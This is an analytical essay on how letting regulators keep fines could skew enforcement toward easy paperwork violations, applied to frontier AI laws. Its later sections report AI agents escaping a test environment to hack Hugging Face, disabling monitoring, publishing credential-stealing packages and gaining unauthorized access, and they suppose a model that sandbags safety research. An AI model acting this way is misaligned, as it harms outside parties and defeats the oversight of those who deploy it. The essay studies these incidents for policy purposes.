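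Retention should also affect what an agency asks for when it has a strong case. It can demand money or seek an order that makes the company change its conduct (*injunctive relief*). Many companies would rather pay, because a payment ends the matter while an order can interfere with the business for years. Suppose the imaginary AI regulator found good evidence of thin testing. It could settle and add $5 million to its budget, or it could make the dozen developers restore the tests they had cut and spend years checking that they did, which would only add to its costs. Retention could therefore leave a diffuse risk in place even when the regulator takes the case.

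Lemos and Minzner see a similar trade in wetlands protection. Environmental agencies commonly required developers who damaged a wetland to restore or preserve another one. Some agencies then began accepting a fee instead, which might not go toward protecting wetlands.

An agency that keeps part of the penalties it collects has less financial reason to prevent violations, since refusing a license or stopping a dangerous activity early brings in no penalty. Landes and Posner worried that private enforcers would wait to act against a crime until doing so became more profitable. Lemos and Minzner think the temptation to wait is greater for a public agency than for a victim who sues, because a victim who waited would suffer the harm.

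Their third prediction is that agencies with overlapping powers may compete for the most lucrative cases. This could improve enforcement if the better enforcer won. But if a settlement with one agency blocks action by the others, the company can settle with whichever agency demands the least. In *Rebooting Administrative Enforcement for the Information Economy*, Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2026) want several agencies to police technology companies, so that no single agency's inaction can leave a law unenforced. The agencies would share evidence and consult each other before bringing cases. Agencies that kept their penalties would have a reason to resist sharing valuable cases.

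Lemos and Minzner are much less sure whether retention would favor large cases or easy ones. An agency that keeps its penalties loses money when it lets a big company off lightly, so it has reason to press large cases harder. But big companies can fight back, and a series of quick wins may bring in more money for the same effort. They argue that financial incentives motivate an agency to enforce but don't direct it toward particular cases.

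### Record fines at agencies that keep nothing

Agencies seek large fines even when fines don't fund their operating budgets. *Should Agencies Enforce?* (Minzner 2015) lists record penalties that four federal agencies imposed between June 2012 and January 2014, ranging from $200 million to $619 million. None of the four relied on fines for its operating budget. Lemos and Minzner examined 19 SEC press releases announcing the outcomes of enforcement cases in 2011 and 2012. All 19 mentioned the financial penalty, and 14 put the amount in the headline.

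Agencies may want this kind of publicity most when the public is angry with them. An explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine killed 29 workers in 2010, and pipeline explosions in California and Pennsylvania killed 13 people over the following year. The agencies that regulate mines and pipelines both cited their penalty totals when they asked Congress for their 2013 budgets. The federal workplace safety agency, which had faced no similar recent disaster, didn't mention its total. This comparison covers only a few agencies, but it suggests that an AI regulator might become much more eager to impose large fines after an accident, regardless of where the money went.

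A large fine can attract publicity even if the company never pays it, but it adds to a regulator's budget only when it is collected. By 2003, the SEC had collected 40% of the fines it imposed between 1997 and 2002, and the CFTC had collected 45%. The Environmental Protection Agency resisted calls to publish what it collected, arguing that announcing only the penalties it imposed was a better deterrent. A regulator funded by fines would have to take collection more seriously. That would make its penalties a more credible threat, but it would also give the regulator a reason to pursue companies that could pay promptly rather than startups that might go bankrupt.

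### The case for retention

Lemos and Minzner think keeping penalty money could help an agency that enforces too little. Their example is the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which acts against dangerous products such as faulty cribs. In 2008, Congress raised the commission's maximum fine for one violator from $1.25 million to $15 million. Its total penalties rose from $3.7 million that year to $9.8 million in 2009, before falling to an average of $4.9 million over the next three years.

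The power to impose larger fines therefore did little to make the commission impose them. Lemos and Minzner think a revolving fund might encourage it to do so, especially since its penalties were tiny compared with its budget request of about $122 million. An AI law could have the same problem if it set huge maximum fines but left enforcement to a regulator reluctant to impose them.

They are not too worried that the CPSC would neglect product recalls in order to collect fines. Recalls are as easy to count as dollars, so Congress would notice a drop in recalls, and companies usually want dangerous products off the market anyway. An AI regulator could count the models that developers withdrew at its request, but would find it much harder to count the accidents that better testing had prevented.

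Cohen and colleagues argue that underfunded agencies also feel pressure to settle and to avoid complex litigation. If they are right, the extra money from keeping part of the penalties might make an agency more willing to take on hard cases.

Cohen and colleagues also criticize many existing orders. They say the Federal Trade Commission typically requires a company to set up a privacy or security program and commission audits, but not to make meaningful changes to its products. The public would lose little if a regulator gave up an order like that for a larger fine, but much more if it gave up an order to redesign a dangerous product.

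### Percentages, caps and costs

Few agencies can keep everything they collect, and the exact limit affects which cases are worth most to them. Lemos and Minzner describe a wide range of state laws from around 2013. Ohio's attorney general could keep up to 11% of any civil recovery, and Kansas put 20% of its antitrust recoveries into a revolving fund. Louisiana's attorney general could add part of the office's civil recoveries to a fund until the fund held $10 million.

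Under Ohio's rule, a $100 million recovery could bring the office $11 million, ten times as much as a $10 million recovery. In Louisiana, once the fund was nearly full, the larger recovery was worth no more to the office than the smaller one. A percentage therefore preserves the incentive to pursue large cases, while a cap weakens it and may encourage an agency to fill the fund from whichever cases are easiest to win.

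Agencies deposited between $480 million and $4.2 billion a year in the federal health care fraud account from 1998 to 2012, but the law limits how much each agency can draw from it. An agency that has reached its limit can't use another large settlement to hire more investigators.

It can still use the settlement to impress Congress. In their report for 2012, the health and justice departments said they had recovered $7.90 for every dollar spent on health care fraud investigations over three years. Advertising a ratio like this discourages hard cases, even those that would bring in more than they cost. In the AI example, with staff days costing $1,000 each, the missing-plan case brings in $9 for every dollar spent. If the regulator also took the thin-testing case, its overall return would fall to about $1.27. Its leaders would have a lower ratio to show Congress, although they would have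 done more to protect the public.

The 2020 ballot measure that created California's privacy agency guaranteed it $10 million a year from the state's general fund and sent its privacy fines to a fund meant to offset enforcement costs. Under a separate law, data brokers, which collect and sell personal information, must register with the agency or face a fine of $200 a day. Those fines go into a fund that can pay for the agency's enforcement if the legislature approves the spending. In 2025, the agency fined the broker behind National Public Data $46,000 for registering 230 days late. The company had also suffered a huge leak of Social Security numbers. A missed registration is almost as easy to prove as a missing safety plan, but policing registration was also the agency's job under this law, so the case is little evidence of how the money affects enforcement.

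Britain lets two regulators keep money from fines only to cover certain costs. In 2022, the government allowed the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, to keep up to £7.5 million a year from its fines to cover litigation costs. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, keeps enough to cover its enforcement costs and passes the rest to the Treasury. It uses the money it keeps to reduce the fees that other firms pay, so a large fine doesn't increase its budget. The data protection rule could help with hard cases, because the regulator can use the fines it keeps to cover its costs when a company fights a fine in court.

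### Medical privacy: many complaints, few payments

The Office for Civil Rights, part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), is a better test of the worry about easy cases. It enforces the privacy rules under HIPAA, the federal law on medical records, and a 2009 law lets it spend HIPAA penalties and settlements on further enforcement. The office's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committees*, its budget request for fiscal 2019, shows how much it planned to rely on this money.

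| Fiscal year | From Congress | From HIPAA settlements | Settlements' share of total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2017 | $38.7 million | $8.1 million | 17% |
| 2018 (estimated) | $38.5 million | $10.5 million | 21% |
| 2019 (requested) | $30.9 million | $13.5 million | 30% |

The request openly proposed using settlement money to offset a cut in the office's grant, much as counties cut police budgets when seizures rose. But the extra $3 million would have replaced only part of the $7.6 million cut. The request was only a proposal, and The HIPAA Journal, a trade publication, reports that Congress increased the office's funding in line with inflation between 2017 and 2021.

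In 2019, the office began a campaign against medical providers that failed to give patients their own records on time. These cases are usually small and easy to prove, because a provider generally has 30 days to respond and the correspondence is dated. Security cases can require investigators to work out how hackers got in and whether the provider's precautions were adequate. In October 2024, HHS imposed a $70,000 penalty on a dental practice for failing to provide records promptly. Its ransomware and other security cases from July to October that year included payments ranging from $90,000 to $950,000.

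The money doesn't easily explain this pattern, though it seems to match what critics of fine-funding predict. At $70,000 each, the office would have needed more than 190 records cases to raise the $13.5 million in its 2019 request, and it brought only dozens over several years. The cases might still have raised a lot for the staff time they took, but the published figures don't include the hours spent on each kind of case.

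In the same year, the office reduced its own power to raise money. It decided that it had misread the law in 2009 and lowered the annual limits on penalties for all but the most serious category of violation. The limits had been $1.5 million in every category, and three of them fell to between $25,000 and $250,000. An agency interested only in revenue would probably not have done this voluntarily. The HIPAA Journal reports that the office's income from enforcement then declined, and that in September 2021 it asked Congress for higher penalties. This request is consistent with needing the money, but also with believing that its fines were too low to deter anyone.

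In January 2021, a federal appeals court made large security cases riskier by throwing out a $4.3 million penalty against the University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center, which had lost unencrypted devices containing patient data. The HIPAA Journal says the court found the office's approach arbitrary, capricious and contrary to law. The ruling may have encouraged the office to continue its records campaign, which had already started more than a year earlier.

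Policy is a simpler explanation for why the campaign began. The office had publicly made patients' access to their records a priority, and it might have done so even if all the penalties had gone to the Treasury. Staffing probably mattered too. HealthITSecurity's *HHS Requests $78M in Funding For OCR in Next Fiscal Year* reports that the office's enforcement staff had shrunk by 45%, which HHS blamed on flat budgets and inflation. Losing that many staff would have made simple cases appealing even to an office that kept none of the penalties.

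The office's performance targets gave it another reason to favor them. The targets covered how many organizations corrected their practices, what proportion of cases the office closed and how quickly, but not how much money it collected. An office could improve its closure rate by choosing simple cases. But this office stopped reviewing Medicare applications in fiscal 2016 because complaints were increasing every year, which left it with fewer corrective actions to report and more staff time for complex investigations.

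There is also little sign that the office collected fines instead of making organizations change their conduct. The HIPAA Journal's *HIPAA Enforcement Trends and Outlook* reports that by February 2023 the office had required changes in more than 30,000 cases and obtained money in 130, for a total of about $135 million. In 2024, it resolved 28,228 complaints, and nine complaint investigations ended in a payment, totaling about $1.2 million, according to HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Compliance Report to Congress 2024*. The settlements among them also included plans to correct the problem. When the office asked for larger fines, it also asked for the power to seek injunctive relief, according to the headline of *OCR current fines too low to spur compliance* (2022). Lemos and Minzner's theory suggests the office would be less interested in such orders, though it might have wanted them even more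 if it could not keep the money.

Penalties have been an unreliable source of funding for the office. Report on Patient Privacy (2022) says the office requested $60.2 million for fiscal 2023, a 55% increase, and wanted to hire 91 more people, partly to reduce a backlog of complaints. The HIPAA Journal later concluded that settlement money could no longer cover the shortfall and that the office couldn't afford to investigate more hacking cases, although these often produce multimillion-dollar penalties. A bigger grant looks unlikely for 2027 because the administration has proposed cutting the HHS budget by 12.5% (The HIPAA Journal, *Trump Administration Proposes 12.5% Cut to HHS Budget for FY 2027*).

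The office has nevertheless continued to bring security cases. HHS announced ransomware settlements with a health plan in June 2026 and a healthcare system in July. The office could keep HIPAA settlement money before, during and after the height of the records campaign, so the funding rule alone can't explain why its priorities changed. The rule could have mattered more in years when the office needed the money more.

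### What a comparison group would add

The medical privacy office's records can show that it spent settlement money on enforcement and asked for larger penalties when its income fell, but not which cases it would have brought if the money had gone to the Treasury.

The office also investigates discrimination in health programs, but those cases add nothing to its HIPAA settlement money. In fiscal 2017, its closures equaled 98% of the privacy cases it received and 81% of the civil rights cases. It exceeded its target for privacy and missed its target for civil rights. This gap is what we would expect if settlement money drew effort away from civil rights, but either of two other causes could have produced it without any financial motive. Civil rights complaints had risen by 48% in a year, compared with 18% for privacy cases. A court had also blocked part of a discrimination rule, and government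 lawyers had to check many complaints to make sure the office obeyed the order.

A more useful study would compare similar agencies before and after only some of them gained or lost the right to keep penalties. State attorneys general may make this possible, because they keep different shares and legislatures sometimes change those shares. A researcher could also compare cases within one office before and after a rule change, for example antitrust cases that feed a revolving fund and consumer cases that don't. Lemos and Minzner cite an *Antitrust Law Journal* article arguing that state attorneys general, who often keep a share, focus more on penalties and costs than federal enforcers who keep nothing. That fits the prediction, but state and federal enforcers also differ in their powers, staff and politics.

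The medical privacy office may soon provide its own partial test of whether keeping penalties affects which cases a regulator pursues. The 2009 law also requires it to share some of its penalties and settlements with people harmed by the violations, which will leave less for the office. If it then brought fewer cases with large payments and more that ended only in corrective orders, that would suggest the money had influenced its choices. The evidence would be stronger if a similar agency that had never kept its penalties showed no such change.

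Laboratory research has begun to examine who should receive fines, but mainly by studying how offenders respond. *Fines as enforcers' rewards or as a transfer to society at large?* (Baumann, Bienenstock and colleagues, 2022) compared behavior when enforcers kept the fines with behavior when the money went to society, and found that the threat of a fine deterred people at least as well when the enforcer kept it. This somewhat eases Parrillo's concern that people resist officials with a profit motive, although a laboratory fine differs greatly from a dispute between a regulator and an AI developer. The experiment doesn't show which violations an agency would pursue.

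### Tax collectors in Pakistan

The strongest evidence that money changes officials' behavior comes from tax collection. *Tax Farming Redux* (Adnan Khan, Asim Khwaja and Benjamin Olken, 2016) reports a randomized trial in Punjab, Pakistan, that assigned 482 property tax units either to one of three performance pay schemes or to a control group. One scheme paid collectors only for the revenue they raised, while the others also based pay on the accuracy of their property assessments or on taxpayer satisfaction.

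After two years, units with performance pay had raised about 10% more revenue than the control group. The scheme based purely on revenue raised the most, about 14% more than the control group, and did not do much worse than the other schemes on accuracy or taxpayer satisfaction. Khan and colleagues assigned the schemes at random, so they can attribute the extra revenue to the pay rather than to differences between the places.

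The money came from a small number of properties that collectors began to tax at their true value. Most owners in the areas with performance pay paid no more tax than before, but they reported higher bribes. Suppose an owner should be paying $1,000 more in tax. A collector on a flat salary might overlook this for a small bribe. If the collector can earn 30% of the extra tax, the owner has to offer more than $300. If they agree on a bribe, the state gets none of the extra tax. Otherwise, the collector reassesses the property and the tax bill jumps. Partial rewards left England's private informers open to bribes for the same reason.

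The trial supports the claim that paying enforcers by results brings in more money. It also shows that the extra effort can fall very unevenly, with a few owners paying much more tax and most paying no more than before. It doesn't show that collectors neglected other duties. Because all the cases involved the same kind of tax, it also can't show whether a regulator would pursue missed deadlines rather than inadequate testing.

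Because the rewards went to individual collectors, the larger bribes are stronger evidence about the risks of personal bonuses than about the risks of letting an agency keep penalties. But an agency that kept its fines could make a similar bargain openly. A developer might offer to pay $10 million instead of $5 million if the regulator dropped its demand for better testing. The regulator could then announce a record settlement and hire more investigators, even though the developer had not improved its testing.

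## Which AI violations would bring in money, and which would not

How much a fine-funded AI regulator could earn from a violation depends on what the law requires, how large a fine it allows and how hard the violation is to prove. Most of the legal duties of developers of the most advanced models come from the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect them from theft, and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect these models, restrict access to them in Europe and fine their developers, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

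SB 53 relies more on disclosure. A large developer must publish a *safety framework* that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the National Law Review. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of its own models every three months. The penalty clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, covers missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and failure to follow the developer's own framework. Penalties depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. Legislators had cut that maximum from $10 million, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) noted.

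These penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million a year in revenue. Smaller developers of frontier models must report incidents too, but the state would collect nothing under this clause if they didn't.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Its maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

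The table below lists breaches roughly from easiest to hardest to prove, followed by two dangers that none of the three laws clearly covers.

| Duty or danger | How a breach comes to light | How an enforcer proves it | Maximum penalty | Harm at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (California, New York) | Anyone can check the website | The deadline has passed and the document is missing | $1 million; $3 million for repeats in New York | Small in itself, but outsiders can't check the company's plans |
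| Answer the regulator's questions (EU) | The regulator is still waiting | The regulator's own letter | 3% of sales or €15 million | Depends on what the answers would have revealed |
| Report a serious incident on time (all three) | A victim, employee or journalist reveals it | Dated messages, plus proof that the incident qualifies | 3% of sales or €15 million in the EU; $1 million to $3 million in the states | Often small, but large if others needed a warning |
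| Make no false statements about risk (California, New York) | An employee or a leaked document contradicts the company | Comparing the statement with internal records | $1 million; $3 million for repeats in New York | Can be very large |
| Follow the company's own framework (California) | An employee speaks up, or an accident happens | Comparing conduct with a written promise | $1 million | Can be very large |
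| Reduce serious risks and secure the model (EU) | Official tests, an employee or an accident | Experts argue about what was adequate | 3% of sales or €15 million | Can be catastrophic |
| Gradual loss of human oversight | Perhaps never | Records covering years, if anyone kept them | None, unless the company also broke a duty above | Can be catastrophic |
| Risk created jointly by several developers | Someone compares the companies | No single company caused it | None for the joint risk | Can be catastrophic |

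The dangers near the bottom of the table could do much more harm than those near the top, but the maximum penalty within each law hardly changes, and the last two dangers carry no penalty.

Even a late incident report can be hard to penalize if the law is unclear about what counts as an incident. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that the Act's definition includes deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property, but that "property" seems to mean physical objects. A cyberattack that only exposed data might therefore not qualify. Under the Commission's guidelines, serious cybersecurity breaches do count, but the guidelines aren't binding.

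LawAI points out in a guide for AI companies' technical staff that California sets no minimum safety standards for the frameworks. A developer that cuts back its testing breaks the law only if it had promised more. In the hypothetical thin-testing case, California could collect nothing from any of the dozen developers whose frameworks were vague enough.

Oversight can also weaken without anyone breaking a rule. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, a paper listed by LawAI, found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while people wrote fewer review comments per line. The paper reports no known published safety regime for frontier AI that requires staff to show they understand what they are building before they can continue. A company whose engineers gradually stopped understanding its systems would owe no fine for that alone.

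Risks that companies create together pose a similar problem. AI company leaders say they want to slow down but feel competitive pressure to go faster. If each company shortens its testing by a week because its rivals did, the industry may become much more dangerous without any one company doing something a court would call unreasonable.

### A late report or weak safeguards?

Suppose a regulator can pursue either a developer that filed an incident report late or one with weak safeguards. The late-report case takes one staff-year and has a 90% chance of producing a $1 million fine, so its expected yield is 0.9 × $1 million, or $900,000 per staff-year. The weak-safeguards case takes 20 staff-years and has a 10% chance of producing a $50 million fine, so its expected yield is 0.1 × $50 million ÷ 20, or $250,000 per staff-year.

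Now suppose that pursuing the late report averts $200,000 of harm on average, and pursuing the weak safeguards averts $100 million. That is $200,000 per staff-year for the report and $5 million for the safeguards. For each year of work, the safeguards case averts 25 times as much harm but brings in less than a third as much money. If the regulator averts the harm only when it wins, the figures fall to $180,000 for the report and $500,000 for the safeguards, so the safeguards case still does more good.

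These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. If a staff-year costs $200,000, the regulator would make $700,000 on the late report and $1 million on the safeguards case after paying its staff. A regulator that could hire freely would want to pursue both, and would favor the report only when it was short of staff.

Late reports may also be scarce, because the laws cover so few companies. A regulator with 25 investigators and five late reports a year could handle all five and still have 20 staff-years left for the safeguards case. With only five investigators, it might never get to the safeguards case.

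### Fines that grow with sales

The ranking by yield also depends on how the law sets fines. The next table uses the same workloads and chances of winning but different fines, for a developer with $30 billion in yearly sales.

| Fines | Late report | Weak safeguards | Yield per staff-year, late report | Yield per staff-year, weak safeguards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original example | $1 million | $50 million | $900,000 | $250,000 |
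| SB 53's maximum for one violation | $1 million | $1 million | $900,000 | $5,000 |
| Small fine for lateness | $100,000 | $50 million | $90,000 | $250,000 |
| 3% of sales for weak safeguards only | $1 million | $900 million | $900,000 | $4.5 million |
| 3% of sales for both | $900 million | $900 million | $810 million | $4.5 million |

When both violations carry the same fine, a late report yields 180 times as much money as weak safeguards. Weak safeguards yield more only if their fine is over 180 times as large. If the fine for a late report stays at $1 million, a fine of 3% of sales is large enough when the developer has more than $6 billion in sales.

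In the second row, a hard case under SB 53 would yield $5,000, which would cover less than two weeks of an investigator's time. California would have to prove 50 separate violations at the maximum penalty to reach the $50 million in the original example.

The EU's maximum fine is the same for a late report as for weak safeguards, but the Commission has to consider how grave a violation is and how long it lasted, so it is very unlikely to demand $900 million for a report that arrived a week late. SB 53 also ties the penalty to severity, and a judge might set it at $100,000 or less for a short delay. If fines do follow severity, the incentive to favor paperwork violations weakens or reverses. But an agency that kept the money would have a reason to describe minor delays as grave.

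A company facing a $900 million fine would also fight harder than one facing $50 million. If its lawyers doubled the regulator's work and halved the regulator's chance of winning, the yield would fall from $4.5 million to about $1.1 million per staff-year, only slightly more than for the late report.

Fines based on sales give the regulator more financial reason to pursue large companies. A startup with €100 million in sales would owe at most €15 million. Ignoring the difference between euros and dollars, the regulator could expect 60 times as much from the large developer for the same weak safeguards. Focusing on large companies may often match the danger, because they tend to build the most powerful models, but the regulator would have less financial reason to pursue a small company with a dangerous model.

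Daily fines, by contrast, would make slow, long-lasting problems more valuable to an enforcer, provided it can prove when they began. They would also give an enforcer that keeps the money a reason to let a violation continue. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September 2026 with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At the maximum rate, a report four days late would cost $1 million and safeguards that stayed weak for 200 days would cost $50 million, the same amounts as in the original example.

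### Investigations up to December 2026

No regulator appears to have collected a fine under any of the three laws by early December 2026. There have been many investigations, though, and the most prominent followed visible incidents.

In July, OpenAI was testing *AI agents*, programs that carry out tasks on their own, when some of them escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*). Bonta sued on November 16. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and became a public nuisance, and he asks a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the risky practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes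 after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has found.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* sets out a weak-safeguards case that is expensive to bring. It alleges that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face told it. The incident made the case easier to prove, because before July the state would have had to argue about whether OpenAI's test environment *might* fail.

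The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53, although an unfair competition claim can rest on violations of other laws. SB 53 might not have helped much. LawAI explains that under SB 53 developers must report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, so the incident may not have triggered the reporting duty.

Unfair competition law can also bring in far more money than SB 53. It allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person misled. If a court counted one million Californians, the maximum would be $2.5 billion, while the maximum penalty for a single false statement under SB 53 is $1 million. Section 17206 of California's Business and Professions Code reserves the unfair competition penalties for enforcing consumer protection laws, so some of the money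 could return to Bonta's office. The suit is still weak evidence that money influences the choice of cases, because the hack gave any attorney general ample reason to act, and Bonta is seeking changes in OpenAI's conduct as well as money.

The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, began by sending companies formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to August 24. Mills dates them to September 1 and reports that they went to more than 30 companies and covered safety, security and copyright.

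The AI Office also questioned OpenAI about Hugging Face and Anthropic, another leading developer, about a model that had gained access to three outside organizations without permission. It sent the questions after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews. Stanciuc (2026) reported on December 6 in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month, but the decision may be delayed until January, according to Faisal (2026) in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*.

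Whether the Act applies at all may matter more than the size of any fine. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape while a company is still testing them. An internal model was behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI says it never intended to release that model. LawAI argues that the EU can still demand a report because a second model, which OpenAI released during the incident, also took part.

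The US Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers, according to reports Duball cited on October 2 in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Other cases concern harm to users. In June, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive over ChatGPT, seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). Boone counts at least eight states with suits alleging that the chatbot hurts children, gives dangerous medical advice or encourages violence and suicide. California has also investigated xAI because its chatbot, Grok, generated sexual images of people without their consent (Ho, *California Just Built an AI Enforcement Unit*, 2026).

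The closest real example of a missing safety plan is an allegation by a watchdog group, the Midas Project. It said in September that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including one on "loss of control", but hadn't done so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). California could investigate this cheaply, since someone could compare the promise with the website in an afternoon. Yet Bonta's suit two months later pursued much more difficult claims.

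These cases don't support the prediction that enforcers will always choose paperwork violations. But none of these enforcers depends on AI fines for its survival, and most of them acted after someone had been harmed. Even with ordinary funding, none has announced a case about a gradual loss of oversight or a risk created jointly by several developers, so a fine-funded regulator that ignored such risks might be no worse than the existing ones.

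Legislators can also make harmful incidents easier to penalize by changing what an enforcer has to prove. A New Jersey bill would let the attorney general seek large penalties whenever a developer's AI system engages in criminal conduct, according to an article on LawAI's site by the bill's sponsor, Andrew Macurdy, and the law professor Gabriel Weil. If the bill cut the weak-safeguards case to 5 staff-years and raised the chance of winning to 60%, the yield would be $6 million per staff-year. But the attorney general would still need a crime to bring the case, so the bill would do nothing about safeguards that hadn't yet failed.

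### When companies report themselves

Much of what regulators know about misbehaving AI agents comes from the companies that develop them. Fortune reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 19 such cases. Companies can also find problems that outsiders could hardly find. Suppose a developer's tests showed that one of its models did worse work on safety research than on similar tasks, and that the developer's monitoring had missed the difference. Regulators would probably learn of this only if the developer published the result.

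A disclosure like this lets a fine-funded enforcer start a case at little cost, because the company has already found the problem, gathered the evidence and admitted what happened. Not every disclosure reveals a violation, but even a lawful problem can help prove that a company's public assurances were false.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, draws on the company's own disclosures. It cites OpenAI's announcement that its agents had disabled monitoring, and a research report in which the company found that more capable models are harder to supervise. The complaint adds that OpenAI recently admitted to the California Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But the state also complains that OpenAI disclosed too little, accusing it of stonewalling and of answering subpoenas mostly with public information.

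A company that cared only about money would hide an incident if it expected disclosure to cost more. Suppose the fine is $20 million, and the regulator would discover a hidden incident 10% of the time and add $1 million for failing to report it. Hiding the incident would cost an average of 0.1 × $21 million, or $2.1 million. If a company that discloses has a 90% chance of paying the full fine, disclosure would cost an average of $18 million.

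Economists' standard answer to this problem is to charge violators who report themselves slightly less than they would expect to pay, on average, if they kept quiet. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, 1994) showed that potential violators then face almost the same expected penalty, and the regulator spends less on detection. In the example, a fine of $2 million would be low enough to give companies a reason to come forward.

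A fine-funded regulator would not necessarily oppose such leniency. If ten companies had incidents and none disclosed them, it would catch one on average and collect $21 million. If all ten disclosed and paid $2 million each, it would collect $20 million and need far fewer investigators. But once they had disclosed, it could collect an average of $180 million by demanding the full fine. An agency facing layoffs might do that even though nobody would trust it afterward.

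Even an enforcer that doesn't keep fines might break a promise of leniency, because a large penalty attracts news coverage. An agency that keeps fines would also have a budgetary reason to break its promise, and companies would know that. A promise the agency could not revoke would therefore matter more if fines funded the agency.

Companies that report incidents currently get modest protection. Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI suggests that regulators could go further and shield reporting companies from sanctions, as aviation regulators do. In California, incident reports are exempt from public records requests, according to the California Legislature's summary of SB 53. This protects companies from bad publicity but not from the attorney general, who can see the reports.

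Fear of fines would suppress some disclosures more than others. OpenAI could hardly have hidden the Hugging Face attack, because the victim discovered it. But a developer whose model did worse work on safety research could easily keep quiet about it, since it would have harmed no outsider and few people inside the company would know. Fines are therefore most likely to suppress disclosures about dangers that are still building up inside a company, where regulators have the fewest other sources of information.

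Companies still have reasons to disclose such things. They may want to warn other developers, keep the trust of their own researchers or avoid a worse scandal later. OpenAI published its research on the difficulty of supervising more capable models even after California had subpoenaed the company in an investigation. We don't know how much the threat of fines has changed what companies disclose, because we can't see which reports they decided not to write.

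### Catastrophes that ruin the payer

Fines deter a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion is considering a project with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can lose at most $500 billion, so its own expected loss is $5 billion and it has a financial reason to consider only a twentieth of the expected harm.

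The fines in current laws are far smaller. If the developer had $30 billion in sales, its expected fine from the disaster would be $9 million under the EU's maximum and $10,000 under SB 53's maximum for one violation. Either fine would be insignificant next to the lawsuits, which would already have bankrupted the company, and a bad enough disaster might leave no regulator to collect a fine.

If fines rise with the damage, they affect the regulator's incentives as well as the company's. The Commission would collect the most from accidents that do great damage but that the company survives. It would collect nothing for preventing a catastrophe, and keeping a dangerous model off the European market could even reduce the sales on which it bases future fines.

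Making companies pay damages after harm occurs has the same limit. *AI Governance Under Political Constraints*, an article listed by LawAI, defends *strict liability*, under which a developer pays for the harm its AI causes however careful it was. It argues that governments don't have to agree in advance about how dangerous AI is, because damages are based on the harm that occurs. This is an advantage for accidents whose damages a company can afford, but nobody could collect damages after human extinction.

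The law therefore has to penalize companies for what they do before a catastrophe. Safeguards are hard to judge while they still seem to be working, so enforcers will often have to rely on documents, reports and broken promises.

### Paperwork that exposes hidden risks

Paperwork violations may thus deserve more attention than the harm figures in the yield example suggest. A regulator can't know that an incident was minor until it reads the report, so a late report can matter even when the incident was minor. The assessments that the Midas Project said were missing concerned a serious risk, that of losing control of a model.

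In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. LawAI writes that OpenAI didn't report this to the AI Office, possibly because the duty to report was unclear. If the company had known what its agents were doing and reported it promptly, regulators could have asked about its test environment two months before the Hugging Face attack.

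Documents also make hard cases easier. Cohen and colleagues argue that agencies can't see how companies' systems work, and so can't gather the reliable evidence they would need to win at trial. Suppose strict enforcement of reporting duties gave a regulator good enough records to halve the work on the weak-safeguards case, to 10 staff-years, and raise its chance of winning to 30%. The case would then yield 0.3 × $50 million ÷ 10, or $1.5 million per staff-year, more than the $900,000 for the late report. Enforcing the reporting duties would have made the weak-safeguards case worth bringing, even for a regulator interested only in money.

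A published framework helps in a similar way. If a company promised to run twelve tests, a court can check whether it ran them without needing experts to judge whether the company tests its models enough. SB 53 makes those promises enforceable.

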